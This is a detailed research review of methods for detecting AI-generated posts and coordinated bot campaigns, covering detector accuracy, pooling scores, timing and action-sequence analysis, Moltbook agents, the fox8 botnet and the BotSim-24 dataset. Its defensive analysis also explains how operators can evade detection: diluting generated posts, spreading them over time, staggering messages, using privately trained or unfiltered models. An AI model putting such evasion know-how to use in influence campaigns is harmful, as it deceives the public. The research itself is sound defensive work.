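False alarms increase in shorter passages because an average over fewer tokens varies more. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean flags 5% of human texts. With 10 tokens instead of 200, the standard deviation is √20 = 4.47 times as large, so the same threshold is only 1.645 / 4.47 = 0.37 standard deviations above the mean and flags about 36% of human texts. This is not far from the 29.4% that Janga and Zhan measured. A simpler detector based on likelihood gave only 1% false alarms at 10 tokens with its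 200-token threshold, because its typical score for human text fell in short passages. However, it caught hardly any generated text at that length.

Commercial detectors also work better on longer texts. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses one called Pangram, which performs best on complete sentences totalling more than 100 words. The study uses Pangram's results to compare overall levels of generated content, not to classify individual documents with certainty.

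Detectors trained on labelled examples can do better on short texts. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut student essays from about 300 words to as few as 50. All the detectors performed worse on the shorter texts, but performance declined the least for one based on RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classification.

Trokhymovych and colleagues trained such detectors on realistic imitations of social media users. They took real discussions from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, gave a model a description of a user and sometimes examples of that user's past conversations, and had it write a reply in the user's place. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.920 on posts of up to 50 characters and 0.990 on posts of more than 150. Binoculars had AUCs of 0.615 and 0.780 on the same two groups.

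These detectors did much worse on single posts from the ChatGPT botnet fox8, which the team had not used for training. But averaging the scores of all of an account's posts recovered most of the loss:

| Detector | Single posts, team's own data | Single posts, fox8 | Whole accounts, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Classifier trained on another social media collection | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
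| RoBERTa type, trained on the imitations | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| mBERT type, trained on the imitations | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The improvement is what one would expect from averaging many weak measurements. If human and generated posts have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and an account's posts provide independent evidence, averaging N posts makes the gap between the two groups √N times as large relative to the spread. The AUC becomes

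AUC(N) = Φ(√N × Φ⁻¹(AUC(1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.720, 20 posts should give 0.995. Trokhymovych and colleagues measured about 0.97, which the formula would give for ten posts. Posts by one account share a style and a subject, so each additional one provides less new evidence.

An operator can narrow the gap in averages by mixing generated posts with copied or human ones. If only one post in five comes from a model, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, and an analyst would need about 25 times as many posts to detect it as reliably.

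The fox8 results also overstate how well detection would work on present-day accounts. As Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge, the botnet predates current models, and researchers found it through messages that openly revealed the use of AI. In their own data, text was harder to detect when it came from the larger of the two models, or when the model had seen the user's earlier conversations.

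Operators can make detection harder still by training a model themselves. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, created 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics with a mixture of open, commercial and specially trained models. Detectors worked when researchers knew the models and had access to them. Detection rates dropped sharply in the more realistic case where an attacker keeps a specially trained model private.

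### Pooling scores across a campaign

Averaging by account does not help much if each account posts only a few times. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, *PLOS ONE*, November 2026) combines scores over users, time windows and topics, so many weak results can add up to evidence of a campaign even if none of its accounts has a long history.

The study first tested this on synthetic campaigns, made by inserting GPT-written messages into streams of real posts. Of the several detectors compared, a RoBERTa detector performed best on individual messages. Combining the message scores then recovered clear patterns of the small inserted campaigns.

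An invented example shows why this can work with an unreliable detector. Suppose a detector catches 60% of generated posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In an hour with 1,000 human posts on a topic, it will flag about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If a campaign adds 100 generated posts in that hour, the expected number of flags rises to 160, more than six standard deviations above normal. The analyst can be fairly confident that something unusual happened, although about 100 of the 160 flagged posts come from people.

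Suppose the operator instead spreads the same 100 posts over ten hours. Each hour has only six extra flags, well within normal variation. Combining all ten hours gives 60 extra flags against a standard deviation of 30, which is weak evidence. *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) similarly concluded from earlier experiments that unreliable classifiers could reveal campaigns as long as these spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

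The calculation assumes that human posts trigger false alarms independently. But a news event may prompt thousands of people to post in the same formal style or paste the same press release, and the number of flags would rise even if there were no campaign.

Researchers know which posts belong to a synthetic campaign, whereas real examples with reliable labels are scarce, partly because platforms restrict data sharing. For this reason, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues had earlier proposed assembling test campaigns from pieces of real ones in *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*. But a synthetic campaign tests only the tactics its designer thought of. A detector that learns to recognise one model's posts may also do worse on another's, as the drop from 0.97 to about 0.71 on fox8 suggests.

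Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found a growing amount of AI-generated content, and coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic tests. Ordinary people were also using chatbots more in 2024, so generated text could have become more common without any increase in covert campaigning. A cluster of generated posts on an emerging topic might come from one operator or from many users reacting to the same news. Shared links, targets or reposts could help distinguish the two.

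### Copied text on Japanese X

Many operators still do not vary their wording. In an October 2026 study, Ichikawa and colleagues examined posts from May 2024 to March 2026 and found 734,173 coordinated accounts, mainly by looking for identical text.

The study started with 1,065,150 accounts that posted mostly in Chinese. After the text was cleaned, a wording counted as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts. The choice of threshold hardly affected the result, because coordinated wordings made up either nearly all or almost none of most accounts' posts. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% reduced the coordinated share of accounts only from 68.9% to 66.8%.

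The coordinated accounts had written about 495 million posts using only 545,291 different wordings. The 5,000 most common wordings made up 98.3% of the posts, and three variants of a single text accounted for 141 million.

X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts by the time the team checked, compared with 22.0% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. This supports the classification, but X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions and may have used the same repetition to find the accounts. In a one-month comparison, 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts also met the criterion, so repeated wording alone does not show that an account belongs to a covert campaign.

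Some operators changed their texts over time. During a surge that began in May 2025, 78.4% of the coordinated posts used wordings that had not appeared in April. Many were variants of a message about an "opportunity" to make money, and new versions replaced old ones from month to month. The method still detected these posts because many accounts repeated each version before it disappeared. A language model that wrote every post afresh would leave no repeated versions to detect.

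Only 0.038% of the posts made political claims, while 22.6% offered money and 29.9% were fragments with no recognisable message. The study also excluded campaigns that posted mainly in Japanese, including those aimed at Japan's domestic politics. It is therefore better evidence about commercial spam than about influence operations.

Ichikawa and colleagues chose the accounts by their repeated wording, so their results cannot show how much coordination uses varied text. They acknowledge that their method would miss campaigns that use AI to vary their phrasing. In their sample, 68.9% of Chinese-language accounts engaged in crude coordination, but the share of all coordination that is crude could be much lower.

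The spammers may have had little reason to vary their text more. The median coordinated account made its first and last posts about 1.8 days apart, and the median gap between the creation of one account and the next was 8.9 seconds. An operator who can replace accounts this quickly loses little when X suspends one. Varied text is more useful to an operator who has spent months building a believable persona.

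## Timing and order of actions when a model runs the account

If a language model only rewrites a script's posts, the script's schedule stays the same, so timing can expose accounts that a search for copied text would miss. When software responds to other people, the timing and order of its actions depend partly on what those people do.

### Synchrony, gaps and daily rhythms

The Rome bots all retweeted their candidate within a few minutes of each new post. An analyst can search for such synchrony by linking accounts that take the same action within a chosen time window. A single match is weak evidence of coordination. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends, memes and hashtags also lead independent users to act alike. Repeated matches between the same accounts are better evidence.

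A time window that suits one platform may be useless on another. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. Between June and August 2025, half of all forwards came within 2.1 hours of the original post, and one in ten came within 1.8 minutes. If 20 unrelated channels forwarded a post at these speeds, about two would do so in the first two minutes. Nobody has reliable labels for the 195 channels, so some may be coordinated, and independent channels could be slower.

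The gaps between one account's own actions provide a different signal. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the mean gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account that posts exactly every hour has a CoV of 0. One that posts at completely random moments has a CoV of about 1, and one that alternates between bursts and long silences has a higher value. The burstiness index, B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), expresses the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work on email, phone calls and text messages, which found that people communicate in bursts. A high CoV is therefore normal for a person.

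Daily rhythms can show when an account's operator works or when its audience is awake. Schneider and colleagues found that ordinary activity in their Reddit data rose from about 12:00 UTC, morning on the US east coast, and declined after 04:00. The Russian trolls were most active between 12:00 and 14:00. The researchers suggest that the trolls wanted to influence American discussions early in the day. But those hours are also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, where the Internet Research Agency had its offices, so the peak could reflect the staff's working day.

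### Acting on events

Some software acts when somebody mentions the account or a relevant post appears, rather than scheduling individual posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that if many independent people fill a feed, and an agent decides separately on each post whether to respond, its actions should come at nearly random moments. The gaps between them should then have a CoV close to 1, and the agent's busy hours should be those of the people it responds to.

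Accounts can still act in synchrony in this arrangement. Ten accounts that watch the same politician, for example, will still act soon after each of the politician's posts. Synchrony weakens when the accounts watch different people or when the operator spreads their actions out. Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted model-written campaigns into real Telegram data so they knew exactly which messages belonged to a campaign. A detector based on synchrony failed once a campaign staggered its messages, which an operator can do without a language model.

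### Posting intervals on Moltbook

Much of the 2026 data on the timing of language-model agents comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened that January. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that users install on their own computers. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent and gives it a checklist of tasks, such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. This timer determines when the model can choose its actions.

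Zerhoudi and colleagues give the default interval as 30 minutes. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives the same figure and predicts that the gaps between automated posts will cluster around it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a cycle of four hours or more. Moltbook changed its instructions to agents six times in the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, which might explain the difference.

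Li and Zerhoudi and colleagues both measured how irregular individual agents' gaps were, but they interpret irregular timing in opposite ways:

| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,838 with at least five posts | the 100 most active that were still posting |
| Actions counted | posts | posts and comments |
| Irregular accounts | 54.8% with a CoV above 1 | 99% with a CoV of 0.7 or more |
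| Interpretation | people prompting agents by hand | software working in batches |

Much of this disagreement could come from which actions are counted. Suppose an agent runs every 30 minutes and publishes one post and four comments at two-second intervals. Its posts are exactly 1,800 seconds apart, so their CoV is 0, which is perfectly regular. With comments included, each cycle has four gaps of 2 seconds and one of 1,792. The mean gap is then 360 seconds and the standard deviation is 716, which gives a CoV of 1.99 and makes the same agent look extremely irregular.

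Li's main evidence for treating irregular agents as human-operated comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that agents under human direction returned first. But Li also reports that regular agents rose from 9.2% of active agents before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is weak evidence about what irregular timing means.

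Short posting histories can also cause misclassification. An agent with five posts has only four gaps between them. If it posted at random moments, those gaps would have a CoV below 0.5 about 13% of the time, and Li's method would count the agent as autonomous. Li puts 15.3% of authors in this category. Many of them had far more than five posts, so most may follow a schedule, but some were probably classified this way by chance.

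Very short gaps between actions are clearer evidence of automation than irregular ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 26.1% of 545,833 gaps were shorter than a second, which is too fast for a person typing. Such gaps would be less likely on a platform that limited how fast accounts could post. According to Li, Moltbook initially had no such limit.

Schedules that are obvious in individual accounts can vanish when an analyst combines them. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour cycle in 220,461 comments over 63.5 hours. The calculation places each comment at its point in the cycle, as if on a clock face, and averages the positions:

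r = |Σ exp(2πi tⱼ / T)| / N,

where tⱼ is the time of comment j, T is four hours and N is the number of comments. If all comments came at the same point in the cycle, r would be 1. If they were spread evenly, it would be 0. The result was 0.031. This does not mean that the agents had no timers, because thousands of timers that started at different moments would also produce an even spread.

The agents also did not share a recognisable daily rhythm. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined the 20 most active agents with histories of at least a day. One spread its actions almost evenly over all 24 hours, while several concentrated most of theirs in two to six hours. Activity around the clock is suspicious, but an account that pauses every night could still be an agent on a computer that its owner turns off. Some of these histories may also be too short to distinguish a daily habit from a single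 busy afternoon.

A platform can measure timing that outside researchers don't see, because the public record of a post contains only its final timestamp. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the requests that agents sent to websites. Claude's were fast and consistent, Gemini's were slow but evenly spaced, and ChatGPT's had the most variable gaps. Such differences might help a site identify the software behind an account.

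### Varied text with shared timing

Moltbook also had accounts that combined high volume with varied text, the combination that matters most for detecting campaigns. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, about a third of those in the initial sample. The average similarity between two comments by the same account was 0.157 for these four, compared with 0.258 for other accounts. A search for repetitive text would therefore have rated them less suspicious than the others.

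Their timing was much more alike. On the 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. These gaps are probably too short to be explained by agents all responding quickly to new posts alone. The four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a post. If two accounts had independently chosen random delays with that average, the median gap would have been about eight minutes.

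Li concludes that one person operated all four accounts, but acknowledges that the varied text could also point to several operators. The timing is good evidence that the accounts shared a process, but it does not identify who controlled that process. The same 12-second gaps would have appeared if the comments had come from a prewritten file.

### What answering people does to the string

Digital DNA contains no times, so a new schedule changes the string only if it changes the order of actions. A model that replies to people changes that order, because each reply adds a C wherever somebody wrote to the account. Two accounts that follow the same script will receive messages at different points.

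Even a few answers shorten the longest common substring considerably. Suppose two accounts run the same script of 1,600 actions, about the average length of the Rome bots' strings, and the script never repeats itself. Without interruptions, they share all 1,600 letters. Now suppose each account adds a reply after a share q of its actions, chosen at random. The match survives each step with probability p = (1 − q)², and the longest unbroken run is about

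ln(n(1 − p)) / ln(1/p)

letters, where n is 1,600. Replies after 1% of actions reduce the shared run to about 170 letters, and replies after 5% reduce it to about 50.

Whether a match of 50 letters is still suspicious depends on the mix of actions. For random strings of this length, the estimate by Arratia and colleagues gives a chance match of about 13 letters if all three actions are equally common, and 66 if one action makes up 90% of the string. Replies shorten matches more in groups than in pairs, because a reply in any member's string can break the run. With replies after only 1% of actions, a particular group of ten accounts would share about 50 letters, compared with 170 for a pair.

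This calculation assumes that a script still chooses the actions other than replies. If a model chooses every action, the accounts may have no common sequence. They could still have a common mix of actions, because they follow similar instructions and serve the same client.

### The missing replies

The Rome bots were conspicuous partly because they never answered anyone. Cresci and colleagues report that dozens of people tried to start conversations with them, usually by replying to a famous quotation they had posted, and got no response. The Russian accounts on Reddit also replied rarely. A script cannot easily hold a conversation, and a paid employee who answers strangers has less time to start new threads. A language model can answer with almost no staff time, so replies may become more common in the sequences of campaign accounts.

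This is an inference from cost. Testing it directly would require comparing one campaign's replies before and after it adopted a language model. Some operations had a reason to reply even without a model. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on coordinated reply attacks, in which campaign accounts fill the comments under an influential person's posts. The commercial operation that Anthropic reported in 2025 used Claude to write comments.

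Data from Moltbook support part of the inference. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments and 1.3 million posts there. If the letter C stood for every kind of reply, it would make up about 84% of all actions, although a few extremely active accounts contribute a large share. Among posts that received comments, the median wait for the first was only 55 seconds.

But these comments seldom became conversations. Eziz found that 9.6% of comments received a direct reply, compared with 36.2% in a sample from six Reddit communities about programming and AI. When a reply came, the median delay was 4.55 seconds. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found a similar pattern in the site's first three and a half days, when 93.5% of comments received no reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in threads with at least one comment, 91.4% of the original posters never commented.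 They cite earlier research in which Reddit users took part in 30% to 40% of the threads they started.

The choice of alphabet therefore affects which of these behaviours an analyst can see. A three-letter digital DNA string would show these agents replying constantly. The Reddit alphabet, which separates comments on a thread from replies to another comment, would show many thread comments and few replies to other comments. A behavioural policy could also record that an agent had received an answer and ignored it. None of these encodings records the time between somebody else's post and the reply, so an analyst would have to measure the 4.55-second delays separately.

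The low reply rates of agents on Moltbook may reflect their instructions more than any limit of the models. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents largely ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in their checklist. An agent whose checklist never mentions returning to old threads will probably not return to them. Influence operations give their software different instructions, so Moltbook's rates are a poor guide to how often campaign accounts will reply.

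### Matching with gaps

In 2017, Cresci and colleagues anticipated that future bots might act more randomly and escape their measure, the longest common substring. They proposed replacing it with the longest common subsequence. A subsequence keeps letters in order but may skip some, so an extra action does not break the match. They also thought the subsequence measure might help detect people hired to post spam, who behave less consistently than programs.

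Suppose a script produces the sequence ATTATTATTA. Account 1 follows it exactly. Account 2 also follows it but replies to two people along the way. Account 3 is unrelated.

| Compared with account 1 | String | Longest common substring | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 2 | ATCTATTCATTA | 4 (ATTA) | 10 (ATTATTATTA) |
| Account 3 | TCAACTACCTAT | 3 (TAT) | 6 (TATATA) |

The substring measure hardly separates the two accounts, with 4 letters against 3. The subsequence measure skips both replies in account 2's string and recovers the entire script.

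It also finds six matching letters in the unrelated account, and this background similarity is its main weakness. If two people each retweet at least 80% of the time, their 1,000-letter strings share a subsequence of at least 800 Ts, whatever order they acted in. Allowing gaps therefore makes the comparison even more dependent on the mix of actions. In the Reddit study, digital DNA with this measure missed most of the trolls, though there were only ten actions per account to compare.

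Comparing subsequences also takes longer than comparing substrings. The standard method fills in a table with one cell for each pair of positions, so two full Twitter timelines need about 10 million cells. Comparing every pair in a set of 1,000 accounts would take about 5 trillion. An analyst could compare substrings first, then compare subsequences only for accounts that other evidence connects.

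### Too regular or too random

Cresci and colleagues expected the bots that escaped their measure to have higher entropy, which could itself be used to detect them. Normalised entropy is the entropy of an account's mix of letters divided by its maximum, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for three letters. It is 0 if the account only ever takes one action and 1 if it takes all three equally often.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) found that simulated bots largely escaped Social Fingerprinting, but the bots' strings had a mean normalised entropy near 1, compared with 0.8 for real people.

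| String or letter mix | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| AAAAAAAAAAAA | 0 |
| ATTTATTTATTT | 0.51 |
| 66% one action, 17% each of the others | 0.80 |
| ACTACTACTACT | 1 |

An account can therefore be suspicious at either end of the scale. The letter mix alone is not enough, because ACTACTACTACT in the last row has the highest possible value even though a simple script could produce it. A compression ratio would reveal the repetition, so an analyst needs both measures to distinguish a varied script from random behaviour.

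The human value is also uncertain. The 2017 study described genuine users' letters as almost evenly distributed, while 0.8 corresponds to a clear preference for one action. Both could be true if some people mainly tweet and others mainly reply, because the letters would then be evenly distributed across the group but not within each person's string. But a detector that scores accounts separately has to use the individual values, and those depend on which users are in the sample.

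A model that chooses an account's actions may not produce strings at either extreme of entropy. It might repeat certain patterns by default or because of its instructions. The 2019 result comes from bots simulated before such accounts existed, so it does not establish how much entropy a model-run account would show.

### Is behaviour harder to fake than text?

Ezzeddine and colleagues argue that behaviour is harder to imitate than language. A model can write fluent English on request, but a troll's sequence also includes how other people respond and whether the troll reacts to them. They suggest that ordinary users post more when others share or praise their posts, while trolls pursue their agenda regardless. Schneider and colleagues also call action patterns "significantly harder to obfuscate than content".

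An operator can reword a message without changing its purpose, but the more time an account spends behaving like an ordinary user, the less it spends promoting the client. The operator also has only partial control over how other people react. A campaign can have its own accounts respond to one another, but this creates connections that an analyst can look for.

Neither study tested the claim on accounts that a language model ran, and the people running the older campaigns they examined may have made little effort to act like ordinary users. The closest test is Schneider and colleagues' simulation of hijacked accounts, in which behaviour-based detection lost its advantage over text-based detection once half of the history was ordinary. Operators could produce such histories more easily if they had an inexpensive way to generate ordinary activity.

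By contrast, Wang and colleagues argue that bots driven by language models adapt their behaviour as well as their language, so detectors can no longer assume that an account's habits stay stable. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) describes a simulator that gives model-driven agents human-like timing. Spognardi also co-invented Social Fingerprinting. The simulator shows that developers can program plausible pauses, but not that the resulting accounts would deceive a detector.

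Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared real Telegram channels more directly with simulated ones built from their histories. The comparison covered a later period that included the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. Daily activity in the simulation correlated with the real data at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for simple statistical models, and it also responded to the war without any instruction to do so. But the simulated channels concentrated too much on the conflict and forwarded one another's posts too widely.

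A common goal can also make agents' behaviour more alike. Orlando and colleagues simulated a network of 40 ordinary users and 10 campaign agents that had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. They gave some groups of agents only the goal, told others who their allies were as well, and had others hold regular planning sessions. They did not tell any group how to coordinate. Agents given their allies' identities coordinated almost as strongly as those that planned together, and both shared more of the same posts than agents given only the goal.

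The paper describes this sharing as more synchronised, but its measure compares which posts the agents shared, not when they shared them. The experiment therefore shows that agents can still share the same posts without a script, but not whether they would share them at the same times. A detector that compares shared posts could find such a group. A digital DNA string would not show the overlap, because it records every share as T, whichever post was shared.

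## Tests on accounts driven by language models

Researchers have tested action-sequence methods on accounts driven by language models from two sources. One is fox8, a real Twitter botnet that posted text from ChatGPT in 2023. The other is BotSim-24, a dataset that mixes simulated accounts with real Reddit users. The methods caught most of the fox8 accounts but did hardly better than guessing on BotSim-24. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers assembled the data.

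### How fox8 came to light

ChatGPT refuses some requests with a stock reply in which it calls itself an AI language model. If an operator doesn't check the output, a bot may tweet the refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of these accounts were probably not bots, since 76 in a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

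While checking the sample, Yang and Menczer noticed bot-like accounts that kept linking to the same three websites. The sites posed as news outlets, took their articles from recognised media, shared an IP address and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Their owner registered all three within two days in February 2023. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of the three. The researchers named this group fox8, after one of the sites.

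The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency and blockchain projects, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. The average account had about 14 followers within the botnet, with little variation, which suggests the operator arranged the connections. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent tweets from each account and found 1,205 that revealed the use of a language model. About 81% of these were refusals to write harmful content. Another 12% were statements that the model could not do something, such as open Twitter to read a tweet it was supposed to answer, which suggests that the operator used ChatGPT to hold conversations. The share of requests that were harmful was probably lower than the share of refusals suggests, because the model seldom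 refuses harmless requests.

### A shared policy or a shared script

On average, fox8 accounts' activity was 25.6% original tweets, 36.1% replies, and 38.4% retweets or quote tweets. This mix varied more among human accounts. Yang and Menczer speculate that "a single probabilistic model" determined what the fox8 accounts did and how often, while ChatGPT wrote the text. Unlike the fox8 accounts, the Rome election bots never answered anyone who wrote to them.

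If so, the accounts shared a behavioural policy but not a script, and Social Fingerprinting might miss them. If each account drew every action independently from the average mix, the longest run shared by two strings of 131 letters, the average length in the data, would be about nine letters. The same would be true of two unrelated people with that mix. None of the fox8 tests used the longest common substring, so this prediction is untested.

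The published figures suggest that one fixed set of probabilities is too simple an explanation, however. If an account made 131 independent draws with a 25.6% chance of an original tweet each time, its share of original tweets would have a standard deviation of

√(0.256 × 0.744 / 131) = 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The measured standard deviation across accounts was 22.4 points. Accounts with few tweets would vary more, but they would need to have only about four tweets each to produce a spread this large. The accounts probably had different probabilities or acted in streaks.

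### Who is missing from fox8

Every fox8 account had posted the giveaway phrase, because the search started from it. Accounts run by the same operator that never posted the phrase are missing, and there may be many of them. The 1,205 leaks amount to barely more than one per account. If leaks occurred at random, with an average of λ per account across the whole botnet, the average among accounts with at least one leak would be

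λ / (1 − e^−λ).

Setting this to 1,205 / 1,140 = 1.06 gives λ ≈ 0.11, so about 89% of the botnet would never have leaked. The true share could be lower because the researchers did not collect some accounts' older tweets, but most of the botnet could still be missing.

Differences between operators matter more than the missing accounts, which may have behaved much like the ones in the data. The fox8 operator didn't use a basic keyword filter, which would have caught the refusals, and may also have taken little care over schedules and targets. Yang and Menczer consider fox8 likely "the tip of the iceberg" because other operators may be less careless. An operator can also use an open model without safeguards, which would seldom produce such refusals. Scores on fox8 may therefore overstate how well a detector would work against a more careful campaign.

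### What BotSim-24 contains

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided this selection problem in *BotSim* by creating the bots themselves. Their dataset, BotSim-24, imitates Reddit and combines 1,907 real users with 1,000 simulated accounts whose posts and comments came from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. It covers six news communities from June 2023 to June 2024. The simulated accounts spread false claims about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, but only inside the simulation.

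The team matched the simulated accounts' activity to that of real users. The published totals show how close the match was:

| | Real users | Simulated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments per account | 43 | 49 |
| New posts | 41.6% | 37.2% |
| Comments on a post | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| Replies to a comment | 4.1% | 2.8% |

A detector that relies mainly on the mix of actions has little useful information here. The team also removed links and formatting from the real users' text because the generated text had none.

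Most of the detectors that Qiao and colleagues tested performed poorly. Labelling every account human would give an accuracy of 65.6%. Standard classifiers that used ten numbers, mainly counts and ratios of posts and comments, reached 71.4% to 77.5%. A neural network that used only the text reached 50.8%.

The best detector, which also used the network of replies between accounts, reached 89.9%. But Qiao and colleagues had collected the human activity in advance, so no real user responded to a simulated account. They acknowledge that this lack of responses helped the network-based detectors. When they reversed some of the links to imitate human responses, performance declined at first.

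The same gap would distort a test of behavioural policies that record the reactions an account receives. A simulated account never receives a reply from a person, so a classifier could learn to recognise this absence rather than the account's behaviour.

### Action sequences alone

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of sequence methods while developing their detector, TRACE-Bot. They tried two versions on both datasets. The first, Pasricha and Hayes's compression detector, classifies accounts by the length and compression ratio of their digital DNA. The second used only TRACE-Bot's own sequence features, the compressed size of each account's string and its compression ratio.

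| Method | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression detector | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| TRACE-Bot's sequence features alone | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The published rates for fox8 are consistent with a test set of 228 bots and 228 humans. The compression detector caught 172 of the bots and wrongly flagged 26 humans, while TRACE-Bot's sequence features caught 187 and wrongly flagged 13.

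On BotSim-24, random guessing would have been right about half the time. According to the paper, the test set kept the dataset's original proportions, but another detector in the same comparison flagged almost every account and had a precision of 50%, so about half of the accounts must have been bots. The other published rates fit 200 bots and 200 humans. With 400 accounts, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The compression detector's 53.0% is therefore consistent with guessing, and 55.0% is weak evidence of a very small signal.

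The paper also lists BotSim-24 as having 1,000 genuine users and 1,906 bots, which roughly reverses the numbers Qiao and colleagues give. If Wang and colleagues also swapped the labels in their experiments, their precision and recall would be for detecting humans instead of bots. Accuracy would not change, so it is the safest measure for this dataset.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, a neural network by Arin and Kutlu scored 96.3% on fox8 and 81.5% on BotSim-24. They describe the network as capturing sequential behaviour but do not specify what information they gave it, so its higher scores may not come from the order of actions.

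### Why the two results differ

Some of the success on fox8 may come from how many tweets the researchers collected from each account. Human accounts in that dataset average 191 tweets, close to the maximum of 200, while the bots average 131. The compression detector uses the string's length directly, and compressed size also depends strongly on length. Both methods could separate many of the accounts without detecting any pattern in their actions. In BotSim-24, the averages are much closer, at 43 and 49. Wang and colleagues did not test string length alone, so its contribution is unknown.

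The alphabet is also a poor fit for BotSim-24. TRACE-Bot uses one letter each for original tweets, retweets and replies, but BotSim-24 contains only posts and comments. Unless the team adapted the alphabet, at most two letters are used, and comments on a post look the same as replies to a comment. The strings omit pauses, so an encoding that includes them, such as BLOC, might have revealed differences that these methods could not.

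Behavioural policies worked well on Reddit for Schneider and colleagues, so the choice of platform does not by itself explain the failure. But the Russian trolls they studied had an unusual mix of actions, while the simulated accounts' mix is not unusual, at least compared with that of the real users in BotSim-24.

The real users in BotSim-24 may be unusual. New posts make up 41.6% of their combined activity. In the Russian troll study, ordinary users started threads in only 4.9% of their actions, and even the group of trolls most like them started threads in only 34.4%. The figures are not fully comparable, because the troll study also counted waiting for a reply as an action and a few prolific posters could raise the BotSim-24 total. Still, Qiao and colleagues kept only activity in six news communities, where their chosen users posted heavily. The simulated accounts' share of new posts,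 37.2%, looks normal beside that of these users but might stand out among ordinary Reddit users.

### What TRACE-Bot's combined score measures

The full version of TRACE-Bot combines profile data, the sequence features, and scores from two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote each post. It uses GPT-2 to convert the profile text into numbers, passes the other measurements through a small neural network, and classifies each account from the combined result. Its accuracy was 98.5% on fox8 and 97.5% on BotSim-24, the highest on both datasets among the detectors that Wang and colleagues compared.

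They then repeated the test with parts of the information removed (ablation). They labelled each row of their table with what they removed, which makes the results easy to misread, so the table below lists what remained.

| Information used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, sequence and generated-text scores | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile and sequence | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Profile and generated-text scores | 97.4% | 94.2% |
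| Sequence and generated-text scores | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Sequence only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Generated-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Using profile data alone, the detector made seven mistakes on 456 fox8 accounts, the same number as the full detector. On 400 BotSim-24 accounts, it made four mistakes and the full detector made ten. The difference of six accounts is small, but there is no sign that the other information helped. Wang and colleagues describe the full detector as essential for stable precision on BotSim-24, but their table gives it a precision of 95.7%, compared with 99.0% for profiles alone.

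Without profiles, combining sequences with generated-text scores gave 92.8% on fox8, higher than either gave alone. On BotSim-24, adding sequences to the text scores made no real difference.

### Shortcuts in the profiles

A classifier that scores 99% from profiles may be using accidental differences between the bots and people in its dataset, so the score alone does not show that profiles distinguish bots from people in general.

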